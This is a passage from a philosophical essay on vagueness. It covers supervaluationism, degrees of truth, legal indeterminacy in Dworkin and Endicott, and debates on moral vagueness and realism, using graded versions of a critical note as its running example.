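The theory has a bigger problem with truth. By Williamson's platitude, "version 50 is cruel" is true if and only if version 50 is cruel, and calling the sentence neither true nor false leads to a contradiction. Fine avoids this by separating two notions of truth. One satisfies the platitude and is exactly as vague as the sentence it describes. The other is definite truth, which he takes to be what people ordinarily mean by "true". It does not satisfy the platitude, so if "version 50 is cruel" is not definitely true, it does not follow that version 50 is not cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that losing the platitude for truth puts serious pressure on the theory.

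Some philosophers have responded by giving up one half of Fine's combination or the other. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) argues that a supervaluationist can solve the sorites paradox without truth-value gaps. Lewis gave up the other half. According to Nolan's *Lewis and Vagueness*, he wrote in a letter in the late 1990s that vague sentences are never true or false, and that speakers aim instead for super-truth or something close to it. *Vague So Untrue* defends a similarly drastic view, on which almost no English sentence is true and people get by because they harmlessly ignore vagueness. On Lewis's view and this one, even "version 80 is cruel" is not, strictly speaking, true, which makes truth much less useful for distinguishing version 80 from version 50.

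### A first cruel version that nobody can name

The last row of the table is the hardest to accept. Premise 2 of the sorites argument is false on every precisification because, wherever the boundary is drawn, some step goes from a version that is not cruel to one that is. Supervaluationists therefore reject the premise and, like epistemicists, assert that there is a first cruel version. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a worry about the "ontological honesty" of this claim. When pressed, supervaluationists add that they do not mean there really is a sharp threshold, which can look like taking back what they just said.

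Fine replies that which version makes the sentence true depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the boundary is at 45, version 45 makes it true, and if it is at 51, version 51 does. There is a first cruel version wherever the boundary is drawn, but no single version is first on every boundary, just as everyone has a mother but no woman is the mother of everyone. Fine also suspects that people resist the claim partly because any particular step would seem arbitrary, and arbitrariness need not involve vagueness. For example, some straw breaks the camel's back even though no straw looks special.

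The camel analogy is less helpful than it seems, because a particular straw does break the camel's back, and an experiment could identify it. On Fine's theory, the feedback series has no particular version to find. A speaker who knew everything would agree that there is a first cruel version but would decline to confirm any of the seven candidates, whereas if epistemicism is true, she could point to version 48.

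So this boundary differs from the epistemicist's, but the words "some" and "or" now work in an unfamiliar way. If a manager says that one of seven employees took the money, we expect this to be true of a particular employee. Dorr (2005), in *Vagueness and many-valued logic*, sets out a rival treatment that keeps this link for "or" by counting an "or" sentence as true only if at least one of its sides is. On that treatment, "version 50 is cruel or it is not" is not true. Fine concedes that calling it true is counter-intuitive, but he thinks that preserving penumbral connections justifies doing so.

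Fine has since changed his mind about the theory, and his later work contrasts a new approach with the supervaluational one that he "previously advocated". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he still thinks nobody can deny, of any single version, that it is either cruel or not cruel. But he does deny the long conjunction that says this of all the versions from 1 to 100, because it implies a sharp cut-off somewhere. A rater who works through the series must suspend judgement at some point, but there is no particular version at which she must do so, and the borderline zone can therefore move.

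Williamson objects that the resulting logic makes too many good inferences invalid. Still, the change of view suggests that critics of the first version had not simply misunderstood it. MacFarlane goes further and argues that most of his rivals' theories still have hidden boundaries of some kind.

### Unclear edges to the unclear range

The range from 45 to 51 was only a supposition. In practice, it would be hard to say why "cruel" could begin at version 45 but not at version 44, when the two may differ by only an adjective. This is higher-order vagueness again. Suppose it is unclear whether the admissible boundaries run from 45 to 51 or from 44 to 52. Version 51 is definitely cruel if they stop at 51, but borderline if 52 is also admissible. It is therefore unclear whether version 51 is borderline, which makes it a borderline case of a borderline case.

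Fine's solution is to apply the method to the word "admissible" itself. That word is vague too, so there are several admissible sets of boundaries, several admissible sets of those sets, and so on. It is then true that some version is the first *definitely* cruel one, but again there is no particular version of which this is true.

Fine sees two ways the construction might end. If the hierarchy stops at some level, then anything even slightly doubtful counts as a clear borderline case, and the zone of doubt has a sharp edge. Otherwise, the set of admissible precisifications is itself intrinsically vague, so it is vague what people's words mean. Neither ending suits someone who hoped to explain all vagueness as undecided meaning within a precise world. Fine adds that people seem to have no clear intuitions beyond two or three levels, but this doesn't tell us which ending to prefer.

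The problem also affects attempts to manage vagueness in practice. Hunt (2016), in *What the Epistemic Account of Vagueness Means for Legal Interpretation*, discusses a law that requires people to give "reasonable assistance" to someone in danger, and a passer-by who turns back before reaching a child drowning in a shallow lake. The philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested dividing such cases into clearly reasonable rescues, clearly unreasonable ones, and a no-man's-land between them in which nobody is liable. But as Hunt points out, it will sometimes be unclear whether a rescue is clearly reasonable. Feinberg would leave juries to decide where reasonable doubts begin, which may well be sensible but still requires them to draw a line.

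Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, finds the same problem in a view he constructs from the work of the legal theorist Hans Kelsen. On this view, a vague law is a frame that contains all the admissible sharpenings of its words, and a judge may choose any of them. Someone selecting "tall" candidates certainly cannot read the word as "over four feet". But the frame has no sharp boundary, so it is sometimes unclear whether the law permits a particular reading.

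### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists also deny that every borderline statement is simply true or false, but they assign degrees of truth instead of leaving a gap. The most popular degree theory uses all the numbers from 0 (fully false) to 1 (fully true). Suppose "cruel" applies to version 43 to degree 0 and to version 53 to degree 1, and the degree rises by a tenth at each step. Then "Version 48 is cruel" is true to degree 0.5.

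This gives an attractive diagnosis of the sorites paradox. "Version 48 is not cruel" is true to degree 0.5 and "version 49 is not cruel" to degree 0.4. On a common rule for conditionals, the conditional from the first to the second is true to degree 0.9, because the drop is only 0.1. Each step in the middle of the series is almost true, which explains why people accept it, but ten such steps lead from full truth to full falsehood.

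These theories usually calculate a complex sentence's degree of truth from the degrees of its parts, giving an "and" sentence the degree of its less true part. "Version 48 is cruel and version 48 is not cruel" is then half true, although it is a contradiction. "Version 48 is cruel and version 49 is not" gets 0.4, although version 49 is harsher. This is the same problem as with the pink and red blob. Oms (2010) describes it as a clash between the intuition that a sentence with indefinite parts should itself be indefinite and the intuition that certain sentences about borderline cases are almost true by definition. Degree theories of this kind preserve the first intuition, and supervaluation preserves the second.

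Theories on which truth comes in degrees also have difficulty explaining hedges. People who won't call a man tall, and won't call him average in height, will still say that he is one or the other. On these theories, an "or" sentence is only as true as its truer part, so the hedge is no truer than one of the two claims those people won't make.

Degrees also leave sharp lines in place. In the example, version 43 is the last one that is not cruel to any degree, and nothing in how people use the word seems to put that line at 43 rather than 42. There are further lines at every other degree. R. M. Sainsbury remarks that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A defender might reply that a polygon approximates a circle better as it gains sides, even though each side is straight. That is a fair defence of degrees as a model, but it doesn't show that version 48 is cruel to degree 0.5 rather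 than 0.51. Supervaluationists could also defend their precise range from 45 to 51 in the same way.

Fine also finds it unclear what a degree of truth could be for words that depend on several dimensions, such as "chair" and "game", though a scale makes some sense for "bald". This doubt matters especially for "cruel". Suppose one note hurts a great deal but has a kind purpose, and another hurts only a little but was written out of spite. A degree theorist has to say that one is more truly called cruel or that they are exactly equal, but usage may not have settled how they compare.

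### Dworkin's right answers

Judges must decide even borderline cases, so law is a good place to ask what follows when usage leaves a word's boundary unsettled. Ronald Dworkin held that nearly every legal dispute has a single right answer, even if the relevant law contains a vague word. Endicott and Hunt examine his reasons.

One of his arguments appeals to rules for interpreting laws. Suppose a law makes sacrilegious contracts invalid, and some contract is a borderline case. A legal system could instruct judges to treat any statement that is not true as false. Even if "this contract is sacrilegious" is neither true nor false, judges would then treat it as false. The contract would be valid, so the word's vagueness would not leave a gap in the law.

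Joseph Raz objected that there is usually no line between clear and unclear cases for such a rule to use. Endicott agrees, since judges would now have to decide whether a contract is *clearly* sacrilegious, and "clearly sacrilegious" has borderline cases too. He also thinks that Dworkin's opponents made their position easier to attack by describing borderline statements as neither true nor false. They should say only that it is unclear whether such statements are true or false. There was no last moment at which Apollo 11 was in the earth's atmosphere, but it did not pass through a region that was neither inside the atmosphere nor outside it. Endicott's view is close to Wright's "open" conception of a borderline case, and it means giving up the truth-value gaps in Fine's theory.

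David Lyons proposed a simpler default, on which a plaintiff loses if the law does not clearly support the claim. Endicott tests this on a sale of goods that are borderline cases of "satisfactory quality". If the buyer has not paid, the seller sues for the price and loses. If the buyer has already paid, the buyer sues to get the money back and loses. The outcome for the same goods therefore depends on whether the buyer paid before the dispute. A legal system can adopt a default like this, as criminal law often does, but it is then an additional rule that the vague word does not imply.

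Dworkin's more important argument is that judges have much more to go on than words. According to Hunt, he held that moral facts can help make a claim about the law true. The injustice of slavery, for example, does not depend on people thinking it unjust. Even if the word, the legislators' intentions and the public's attitudes are all vague, a judge can still ask which decision would show the community's institutions in the best moral light. Dworkin therefore thought that "cruel" and "fair" express contestable concepts, of which people have rival conceptions, and are not vague in the way that "middle-aged" is. The two raters who disagreed about whether honest criticism can ever be cruel seem to fit his description well, because they still have examples of usage to consult but more examples would not help them.

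Dworkin cannot rely on excluded middle to show that there is a right answer about the contract. If Fine's original theory is correct, "this contract is sacrilegious or it is not" can be true even when neither half is true. Dworkin has to argue for a right answer from the reasons that bear on the case.

### The million raves

Endicott replies that the reasons have sorites series of their own. Keeping a prisoner in solitary confinement for 24 hours a day is cruel. 23 hours and 59 minutes seems cruel too, and removing a minute at a time eventually leads to the conclusion that one minute a day is cruel. Cruelty, though a contestable concept, seems to have ordinary borderline cases.

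Endicott's main example is a British law of 1994 that allows the police to shut down a night-time gathering if its loud music is likely to cause "serious distress" to people living nearby. He imagines a million rave organisers appearing at once before Hercules, Dworkin's fictional judge with superhuman intelligence and unlimited patience. The first organiser tormented all of Shropshire. Each of the others played music imperceptibly more quietly than the one before, and the last played "Greensleeves" on a walkman. Hercules must convict or acquit each of them, so he has to find the quietest rave that warrants conviction. He must also justify every verdict by principles that apply to all the cases, but no principle seems able to explain why one organiser is guilty and the next, who did practically the same thing, is innocent.

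It would not help Hercules to learn that "there is a quietest rave" is super-true. He needs to know which one it is.

A judge could look for something precise to rely on, such as the last concert that made a given share of the inhabitants secrete a given amount of adrenalin. Endicott answers that which concert this was would be a matter of luck, and luck cannot justify a conviction. More natural considerations, such as protecting liberty or interpreting criminal laws strictly, are themselves vague. Endicott accepts that the law sometimes has a precise answer where the wording does not. For example, if cyclists must use lights "after dark", a magistrate could reasonably borrow the exact times when other laws require drivers to use theirs.

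Dworkin's defenders could reply that a gram can tip a scale when the weights are nearly equal, so an inaudible difference in volume might tip a balance of reasons. Hunt reads Dworkin this way. If every case has a right answer, there must be a cut-off that Hercules knows and real judges do not. Endicott's argument would then fail, and he allows for this by saying that some cases must be indeterminate *unless* the epistemic view is correct.

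But this ignorance would differ from the kind that Williamson traced to small, unnoticed changes in usage. A real judge who cannot identify the quietest rave that causes "serious distress" may not know how to weigh liberty against a night's sleep, and small changes in the use of the phrase do not explain that. Hunt concludes that epistemicists about law have to account for ignorance of moral considerations as well as of usage. Until they do, the case for a hidden tipping point is weaker than the case for a hidden boundary of "bald".

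### What usage settles and what moral reasons settle

Dworkin and Endicott disagree less about single cases than about whole series of cases. Endicott accepts that a single borderline case does not show that the law is indeterminate in that case. He denies only that reasons could settle every case in the series from Shropshire to the walkman. Both therefore allow that a word can be unsettled even when the question someone used it to ask has an answer.

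Asgeirsson draws a similar distinction for judges, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. In a borderline case, a judge is no better than anyone else at answering "is this drunk driving?" But someone who knows what the legislators were trying to achieve may be better at answering "should this count as drunk driving?" A teacher considering version 50 can likewise leave open whether "cruel" applies and ask whether she should send it. If the poet is nine and a gentler version would teach him just as much, she has a good reason not to send version 50, whether or not "cruel" begins at 51.

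Moral reasons might also help decide which boundaries are admissible, since supervaluationists need not rely on usage alone. Suppose the best account of what is bad about cruelty rules out every boundary above 49. Only the boundaries from 45 to 49 would remain, and version 50 would be cruel on all of them, although no survey of usage would have revealed this. Versions 45 to 48 would still be borderline. This would modestly support Dworkin's view, but Endicott would expect moral reasons to narrow the range no further, leaving more than one admissible boundary.

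The two questions are harder to separate for "wrong" and "permissible". The teacher can ask what she may do without using the word "cruel", but asking what she may do is asking what is permissible. Dougherty describes someone who faces a practical dilemma and judges that one of her options is borderline wrong. A linguistic anthropologist then tells her that her community's conventions turn out to apply "wrong" to it. It would be odd if this ended her dilemma, since she was not wondering how people talk. Some moral realists answer that moral kinds, as well as conventions, determine which meanings are candidates for "wrong". If they are mistaken, semantic indecision explains the teacher's hesitation over "cruel" much better than it explains her hesitation over what she may do.

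## Indeterminacy in morality itself, and the argument from stable meaning

When the teacher asks whether she may send version 50, she does not seem to be asking about words. She could also know every fact about the note, the poet and the likely effect on him, and still find no answer. Perhaps morality itself leaves the matter open. Philosophers call indeterminacy in how things are "ontic vagueness". Schoenfield takes a test for it from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes. Vagueness is ontic if it would remain for an all-knowing speaker of a perfect language, meaning one with exactly the predicates needed to describe the world completely and accurately at its most basic level. If even that description needs vague words, at least some of the vagueness comes from the world.

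Schoenfield argues that if robust moral realism is true and morality is vague at all, its vagueness is ontic. Robust moral realists hold that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, regardless of how people think or talk about them. The necessary truths are those that specify all the circumstances. As Hawthorne points out, a father may normally look away from his child for a second, but not if he has learned that someone will torture her when he does. Schoenfield reaches her conclusion by ruling out semantic and epistemic accounts of moral vagueness, and she does not independently defend ontic vagueness. A reader who is sure that the world cannot be vague can therefore reject robust realism or deny that morality is vague.

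One of her cases is Darryl, the father watching his daughter in the park. In another, Amputations, someone can save lives by cutting off a person's arm. Cutting off the arm is impermissible if it saves one life and permissible if it saves a billion, but there seems to be no exact number at which it becomes permissible.

### Liberal and moral twin earth

Schoenfield imagines a community called Liberal, almost exactly like ours, whose members use the word "permissible" a little more freely. Suppose we would say without hesitation that Darryl may not look away for 50 seconds, while people in Liberal would say just as readily that a father in the same position may. The father in Liberal says, "It is permissible to look away for 50 seconds." Is he right?

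On what Schoenfield calls a shifty view, the sentence is true when the father in Liberal says it, but false when Darryl does. A realist who accepts this cannot explain the difference by saying that the father in Liberal may do more because his neighbours approve. (Local custom does settle some duties, such as the duty not to be rude, but realists deny that it settles every borderline case.) She has to say that "permissible" means something slightly different in Liberal, so the two fathers are not contradicting each other. On the opposing view, which Schoenfield calls rigid, the word means the same in both places and the father in Liberal is mistaken. This makes "permissible" a stable term, meaning that it would keep its reference if people used it slightly differently.

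Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, supports stability with Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons's moral twin earth thought experiment. A twin community speaks a language much like English, and its members blame people who do what they call "wrong", just as we do. But they are more permissive about amputations than we are. Intuitively, their "wrong" applies to the same acts as ours, and we disagree with them about which acts those are. If they instead applied "bald" more loosely than we do, we would simply say that their word covers people with a bit more hair. So "wrong", unlike "bald", seems to be stable.

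The case of "cruel" is less clear. A community that calls version 44 cruel might disagree with us about cruelty or just have a word with a slightly lower threshold. People use "cruel" partly to describe what a remark does to someone and why the speaker made it, which makes it like "bald", but they also use it to condemn, as they do "wrong". Schoenfield's argument is about "permissible", so it bears more directly on what the teacher may do than on whether the note is cruel.

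### Learning what is permissible from a survey

Both of Schoenfield's options are supposed to lead to trouble. Her objection to shifty views involves a linguistic anthropologist much like the one who failed to end the practical dilemma that Dougherty describes. Cheryl is pregnant, and she and her partner would prefer not to have the child because they would miss a holiday with friends. They agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. The anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". Cheryl and her partner are expert philosophers of language, and after a night of work they are relieved to establish that every precisification consistent with the data permits the abortion.

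Schoenfield thinks that no realist should accept this as a way to settle a moral question, though it would be a sensible way to find out who counts as bald. She objects that, on shifty views, facts about usage would be enough by themselves to settle the moral question. She does not claim that these views make the permissibility of abortion *depend* on language, or deny that other people's moral opinions might be useful testimony. If the word is stable, learning what it refers to could also end Cheryl's doubts, but to learn that she would need moral information, such as which property is best suited to guide practical reasoning.

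Hawthorne defended epistemicism against this objection in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2022). Epistemicists accept a shifty view of vague words but deny that anyone can work out the boundary from a folder of data. On their view, Cheryl is therefore ignorant of more than how her neighbours talk. Hawthorne adds that even if she learned which property "permissible" stands for, she might not know whether this abortion has it. She would know if she learned about the property in a helpful form, such as "taking place before day 152".

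Hawthorne's main reply is convincing about the folders, but Schoenfield also objects to the idea that usage could settle the question *in principle*. Hawthorne considers a being that knows exactly how reference depends on physical facts and tells Cheryl that "permissible" applies. He thinks she should then consider her question answered. This seems right, since whatever "permissible" applies to is permissible. Still, the being's answer would depend on tiny differences in how people happened to talk, and it is hard to see why a realist should expect Cheryl to care about those.

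*Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, by Wen (2024), defends shifty views in a different way. Wen cites Abasnezhad and likewise rejects the assumption that linguistic data can conclusively fix whether an act falls under a term. Usage contributes to meaning, but other things may too. Wen compares this to global warming, to which people contribute without having much control over how far the temperature will rise.

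The comparison confuses control with knowledge, since people can measure the temperature without controlling it. The point about other contributing factors is stronger, because a survey that leaves them out might not settle Cheryl's case. But Schoenfield needs surveys to settle only one case that Cheryl seriously doubted, and such a case is hard to rule out if small shifts in usage can change what the word refers to.

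### Wen's shifty realism

Wen also proposes a positive account, which applies the method of precisifications to moral terms and holds that usage can shift what they refer to. To explain the shifts, Wen adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory of names. The name "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland but came to refer to the island, supposedly because Marco Polo misunderstood a report. In Wen's version, speakers add descriptions to a shared file on a name, and enough new entries can change what the name refers to. An entry for "permissible" might be "applies to aborting at 150 days".

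Wen says a realist can accept this because clear cases stay clear. An abortion after one day, for example, is permissible on every precisification, and that does not seem to depend on anyone's opinion. But Wen describes the account as friendly to a *minimal* moral realism. Schoenfield could accept that too, since her thesis is about robust realism.

The theory of names creates a further problem. Suppose some villagers talk about a girl called "Goldilocks" without realising that they have sometimes seen her twin sister. Their descriptions may end up fitting neither girl, and then the name refers to nobody. Wen accepts that the same could happen to a vague moral term, and says that this is what a truth-value gap is. But the gap in a sorites series is supposed to cover only the middle cases. If "permissible" referred to nothing, there would also be no truth about whether Darryl may look away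 for one second, which should trouble any realist.

### Stable meaning without a settled boundary

If shifty views are implausible for "permissible", a supporter of semantic indecision can say that the word is stable. She then has to explain why its meaning stays the same when usage changes. One idea is that some properties act as "reference magnets". Dougherty, as Hawthorne quotes him, gives the example of "orangutan". People's use of the word comes close to picking out a natural biological kind, so the word refers to that kind even if people misapply it a little. A realist could say that "permissible" refers to a natural moral kind in the same way.

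But if a single magnet fixes the word's reference, usage has not left that reference undecided, and the word has an exact boundary. Semantic indecision requires several equally good candidate referents. Suppose these candidates set Darryl's limit at 30 seconds, 31, and so on up to 40. Schoenfield asks whether usage can eliminate any of them.

If usage can eliminate some candidates, one community might firmly reject diversions of more than 35 seconds while another firmly accepts everything up to 35. The word would then have a different range of meanings in each community, which makes it shifty again. If usage can't eliminate any candidates, they would all remain even if everyone agreed without hesitation that 40 seconds is too long. Schoenfield cannot see what could make such a word precise, even for speakers of a perfect language, so its vagueness would be ontic. She also notes that magnets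 normally pull reference towards more natural properties. They don't keep a word indeterminate between equally natural ones when usage favours some over others.

A word's role in reasoning could also explain why its meaning is stable. On Ralph Wedgwood's theory, "better" refers to whatever relation makes it correct to go from "it's better for me to do this than that" to preferring this. Small differences in which acts people call better don't change which relation that is. But on this theory, Amputations has borderline cases only if it is indeterminate which relation makes that step correct. A robust realist thinks a perfect language has moral words, and the theory would apply to them too, so Schoenfield concludes that their reference would also be indeterminate.

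Sud thinks this second explanation succeeds without leading to ontic vagueness. He distinguishes two ways a word can stay stable. With magnets, usage influences what the word refers to, but something stronger outweighs it. When several candidates are tied, however, even a slight influence from usage breaks the tie, which is why magnets could not combine stability with indeterminacy. On his own account, the reference of "wrong" does not depend on which acts people call wrong. The word refers to whatever property makes it most rational to go from "she did something wrong" to blaming her.

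Suppose there are two precise properties, wrong1 and wrong2, and that cutting off a bystander's arm to save five people is wrong1 but not wrong2. Sud finds it incredible that blaming people for acts with one property should be determinately more rational than blaming them for acts with the other. The two may be equally rational, or it may be indeterminate which is more rational because "blame" and "rational" are themselves vague. Either way, it is indeterminate which property "wrong" refers to, and this would still be so if everyone became a little more lenient about amputations, so the word is both stable and vague.

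He also rejects Schoenfield's way of testing for ontic vagueness. Suppose someone introduces "elecuark" and "quarton" by saying that one stands for being an electron and the other for being a quark, without saying which is which. A language could contain these words and still refer only to basic properties. "This is an elecuark" would often be indeterminate in that language, but nobody would conclude that the world is vague. So the test should cover only languages whose words have definite referents. These may include artificial languages that nobody could speak. One of them could have separate words for wrong1 and wrong2 and describe morality without vagueness.

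This seems to me a good reply to the claim that stability *forces* a realist to accept ontic vagueness. But it requires a very large number of precise moral properties, some differing only by a fraction of a second in Darryl's limit. Sud says these might all be basic, or might hold in virtue of a few basic moral properties that nobody has discovered. He admits neither idea is very attractive, but thinks any realist who traces moral vagueness to language is committed to one of them. In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu cites Socrates' claim in Plato's *Republic* that the just and the unjust man differ by 729 in pleasure and pain. Sud's realist can avoid choosing one such number only by accepting that the neighbouring numbers also correspond to real moral properties.

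### What stability does to epistemicism

Stability is a problem for epistemicists because their explanation of ignorance depends on plasticity. Suppose Darryl may in fact look away for up to 34 seconds, and someone correctly guesses this limit. If "permissible" is stable, no small change in usage would have made her words false, so Williamson cannot explain in his usual way why she doesn't know the limit.

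She could still easily have guessed 35, which may be enough to show that she doesn't know. But that explanation makes her ignorance look ordinary. Schoenfield notes that Williamson's account both explains why nobody can find the boundary and distinguishes vagueness from other kinds of ignorance, such as not knowing how many stars there are. A realist who gives it up needs a replacement that can do both.

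In later work, Sorensen offers one candidate explanation. He argues that a truth about a borderline case has no truthmaker, meaning that nothing in the world makes it true. People know contingent truths through causal contact with whatever makes them true, and in a borderline case no such thing exists. Schoenfield replies that realists take basic moral truths to be necessary and don't think anyone learns them through causal contact, just as nobody learns arithmetic that way. If moral knowledge never depended on such contact, its absence can't explain people's ignorance.

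Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor have some sympathy for another replacement, on which only luck explains why a vague word has one exact meaning and not the one next to it. The model is a mathematician who says "let *n* be some natural number", but that sentence isn't vague, so luck doesn't explain what is special about vagueness. The proposal also faces a dilemma. If Cheryl could find out which meaning the word has, she could settle her moral question that way, which seems no better than settling it with a survey. If nobody could find out, there are moral facts that nobody could ever know.

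Hawthorne asks what would follow if "permissible" were stable. On a view he calls "classical magnets", the word refers stably to one highly natural property and classical logic holds. Williamson's theory explains vagueness by plasticity, so it would then imply that "permissible" is not vague. Darryl's case would only look borderline, and people would not know his limit for the same sort of reason that they can't see a rod's length to the nearest nanometre. Hawthorne compares this to our difficulty in telling whether certain creatures are conscious, which may reflect a limit on our abilities rather than a vague boundary.

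Schoenfield allowed for this possibility. It does not contradict her thesis, because she counts it as a view without moral vagueness. But if the classical magnets view is right, moral questions that look borderline have right answers that raters might be missing, even though the standard epistemicist account of vagueness does not apply to those questions. That account used plasticity to explain why careful people should expect to stay ignorant. If the only problem is that human moral judgement is too coarse, a more discerning judge might do better.

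Robust realists might not get stability so easily, however. Hawthorne imagines a series of possible worlds in which the use of "morally good" gradually drifts until the phrase means "made of gorgonzola". However strongly a property attracts reference, there must be two neighbouring worlds in which the phrase refers to different things, and people near that point would be using a plastic term. There might also be many very natural properties close to permissibility, with none that stands out. Small changes in usage could then change what "permissible" refers to. In that case epistemicists could keep their usual explanation, but they would again need an answer to Schoenfield's anthropologist.

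### Moral truths that nobody could know

Even if epistemicists can explain our ignorance, some philosophers think that moral facts are not the kind of fact that can be hidden. Dougherty, whom Hawthorne quotes, suggests that moral facts must by their nature be able to guide action. Constantinescu makes a similar point against non-naturalists, who hold that moral facts are not natural facts and that they give people reasons by their nature. He thinks that something is a reason for a person only if she could come to know a justification that uses it, at least if her reasoning were improved as far as possible. He finds the idea of a reason that could never be anyone's reason almost empty.

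Hawthorne replies that it takes very little to show that there are such truths:

1. Darryl may look away for one second.
2. He may not look away for 300 seconds.
3. So there is some number of seconds for which he may look away, although he may not look away for one second more.
4. There is no number of which anyone can know this.
5. So there is a moral truth that nobody can know.

The third step follows from the first two by standard logic, and no step is about meaning, sharpness or hidden boundaries. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject one of the obvious premises or change the logic. Hawthorne complains that Dougherty and Constantinescu do neither.

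This is a fair challenge, but the conclusion is less alarming on some theories than on others. Fine's original theory also makes the third step true, although no single number makes it true on every precisification. Someone who accepts that theory can agree that "there is a moral truth that nobody can know" but deny that any particular truth is hidden from her, whereas an epistemicist has to say that one is.

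Hawthorne also argues that a truth can affect what people do even if nobody can know it. Cheryl might fear that the abortion is impermissible, or think there is some chance that it is, and take precautions. But he finds it odd for her to spend weeks deliberating once she knows that the case is borderline, because she knows she won't find the answer.

Constantinescu also objects that if permissibility has an exact limit, one father may act permissibly and another impermissibly because the second looked away a nanosecond longer. It seems unjust to praise the first and blame the second. The worry becomes more serious in an example from Dougherty, who credits it to David Manley, in which a zygote develops into a child in an artificial incubator. At some point it has a higher moral status than a cat, but it is hard to believe that this happens in a particular millisecond.

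Hawthorne points out that nearly identical cases can't always deserve exactly the same treatment. Otherwise, we could go step by step from one second to five minutes and would have to treat Darryl the same throughout. The appropriate amount of blame might rise smoothly as he looks away for longer, or it might jump at the boundary. A jump is more natural if the boundary marks a special moral property, while a smooth increase is more plausible if the boundary is only one of many lines that "permissible" might easily have marked. Even a jump need not be large, because a father who only just stays within the limit didn't know that he would, and so doesn't deserve much praise.

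### What a vague morality would cost

Ontic vagueness seems to avoid the trouble with hidden reasons, since an all-knowing adviser would have no hidden answer to give Cheryl. But philosophers have other objections to it, the best known being a one-page argument that Gareth Evans published in 1978. Suppose it is indeterminate whether *a* and *b* are the same object. Then *b* has the property of being indeterminately identical to *a*. But *a* does not have this property, because *a* is determinately identical to itself. If *a* and *b* were the same object, they would have all the same properties. So they are not the same object, and their identity is not indeterminate after all.

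Schoenfield lists this argument among the challenges to ontic vagueness and does not try to answer it. It is less relevant to her view because it concerns identity, and "Darryl may look away for 34 seconds" is not an identity claim. She also avoids committing herself to vague objects or properties. The argument would be more relevant to the claim that it is indeterminate *which* precise property permissibility is, because that claim is about identity.

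Barnes and Robbie Williams have developed a theory of ontic vagueness that need not start from vague objects. In Wen's short summary, reality leaves it unsettled which of several possible states of affairs is actual. Darryl's limit might be 33 seconds in one of them and 34 in another. These alternatives closely resemble Fine's admissible boundaries, except that they are ways morality could be rather than ways to sharpen a word. Every act has a definite moral status within each alternative, so a defender can describe Darryl's case without the kind of vague identity that Evans attacked.

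If every alternative has an exact limit, however, then there is an exact limit whichever alternative is actual. This makes ontic vagueness less useful than Schoenfield hopes. She mentions critics who object to moral views on which a prohibition no longer holds once enough lives are at stake. They say that any exact threshold would be unacceptably arbitrary. Schoenfield replies that if moral vagueness is ontic, it is not clear that there is an exact threshold. On the picture just described there is one, although nothing settles which number it is. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of ontic vagueness would have to change the logic, just as critics of hidden moral truths would.

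Constantinescu puts more pressure on realists. According to Wen, he objects to semantic, epistemic and ontic accounts of moral vagueness. Schoenfield offers readers who reject ontic vagueness a choice between giving up robust realism and denying that morality is vague, and she treats Constantinescu's argument as another route to the same choice. Denying that morality is vague would mean that every case in the park has an exact answer, and that people mistake their ignorance for vagueness.

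A realist can also avoid the choice at an earlier step by questioning the definition of robust realism, which Schoenfield takes partly from Dougherty. On Dougherty's formulation, moral properties belong to the world's deep structure and do not depend on how we conceptualise them. A realist might accept that moral properties don't depend on how we think but deny that they belong to the deep structure. Perhaps acts are wrong because of more basic facts about pain, promises and respect, and a complete description of the world at its most basic level would not need the word "wrong". This realist could still think that the people in Liberal are mistaken about Darryl. But if the perfect language has no moral words, Schoenfield cannot infer from their vagueness that the world is vague.

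It is even harder to believe that a perfect language would need the word "cruel". Its speakers could describe how much version 50 hurts the poet, why the teacher wrote it, and whether a gentler note would have helped him as much. If moral properties are basic, they could also state whether she is morally permitted to send it. Even if morality itself leaves that last question unsettled, whether the note is "cruel" might be unsettled only because of how people use the word.

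## Expressivism: a borderline judgement as an unsettled plan

People who find epistemicism incredible usually object to its boundary that nobody can find. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, points out that most rival theories have one too, because truth-value gaps and degrees of truth also have to begin at some version, and nobody can say which. These rivals therefore have to explain the same ignorance, and once they can, they might as well keep epistemicism's simpler logic. So anyone who wants to resist epistemicism needs an argument that words cannot have such boundaries, and a theory of meaning that does without them.

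### What a listener must be able to recognise

The argument starts from Paul Grice's idea that people who mean something want their listeners to recognise what they intend. Someone who gasps at old news to fool her boss doesn't mean anything by the gasp, because she hopes he won't recognise what she intends. Robert Stalnaker applies this idea to conversation. The participants share a "common ground" of what they jointly take for granted, and an assertion is a proposal to add to it. The proposal works only if everyone can tell what it would add.

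This doesn't yet rule out hidden boundaries. People understand "the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building" without knowing the height of either. Similarly, they could take "George is tall" to mean that his height is above the threshold for "tall" without knowing where that threshold is.

MacFarlane therefore adds that the threshold moves with the speaker's purposes, even when everyone knows the comparison group. Suppose eleven apples lie on a table, from 52 to 92 mm across. Someone who says "give me the large apple" treats one as large, someone who says "give me a few of the large apples" treats several as large, and listeners will normally go along with either. So if there is a threshold, something about the occasion must fix it, but the speaker has seldom chosen one. Calling it "the threshold in play here" doesn't tell listeners which threshold it is. Similarly, if a speaker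 says "that's a nice one" without pointing at anything, listeners don't understand her just by knowing that she means whatever she has in mind. A fuzzy threshold would make the problem worse, since listeners would have to agree on a whole curve instead of a point.

This is a strong argument about "large", but "cruel" is less flexible. If someone raises the threshold for "cruel" to suit her purposes, people are more likely to accuse her of making excuses than to go along. "Permissible" is hardly flexible at all, if the intuitions about moral twin earth are right. Where the threshold doesn't move with the speaker, an epistemicist can repeat what she said about George. So the argument does not clearly extend to the moral words.

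### Planning where to draw the line

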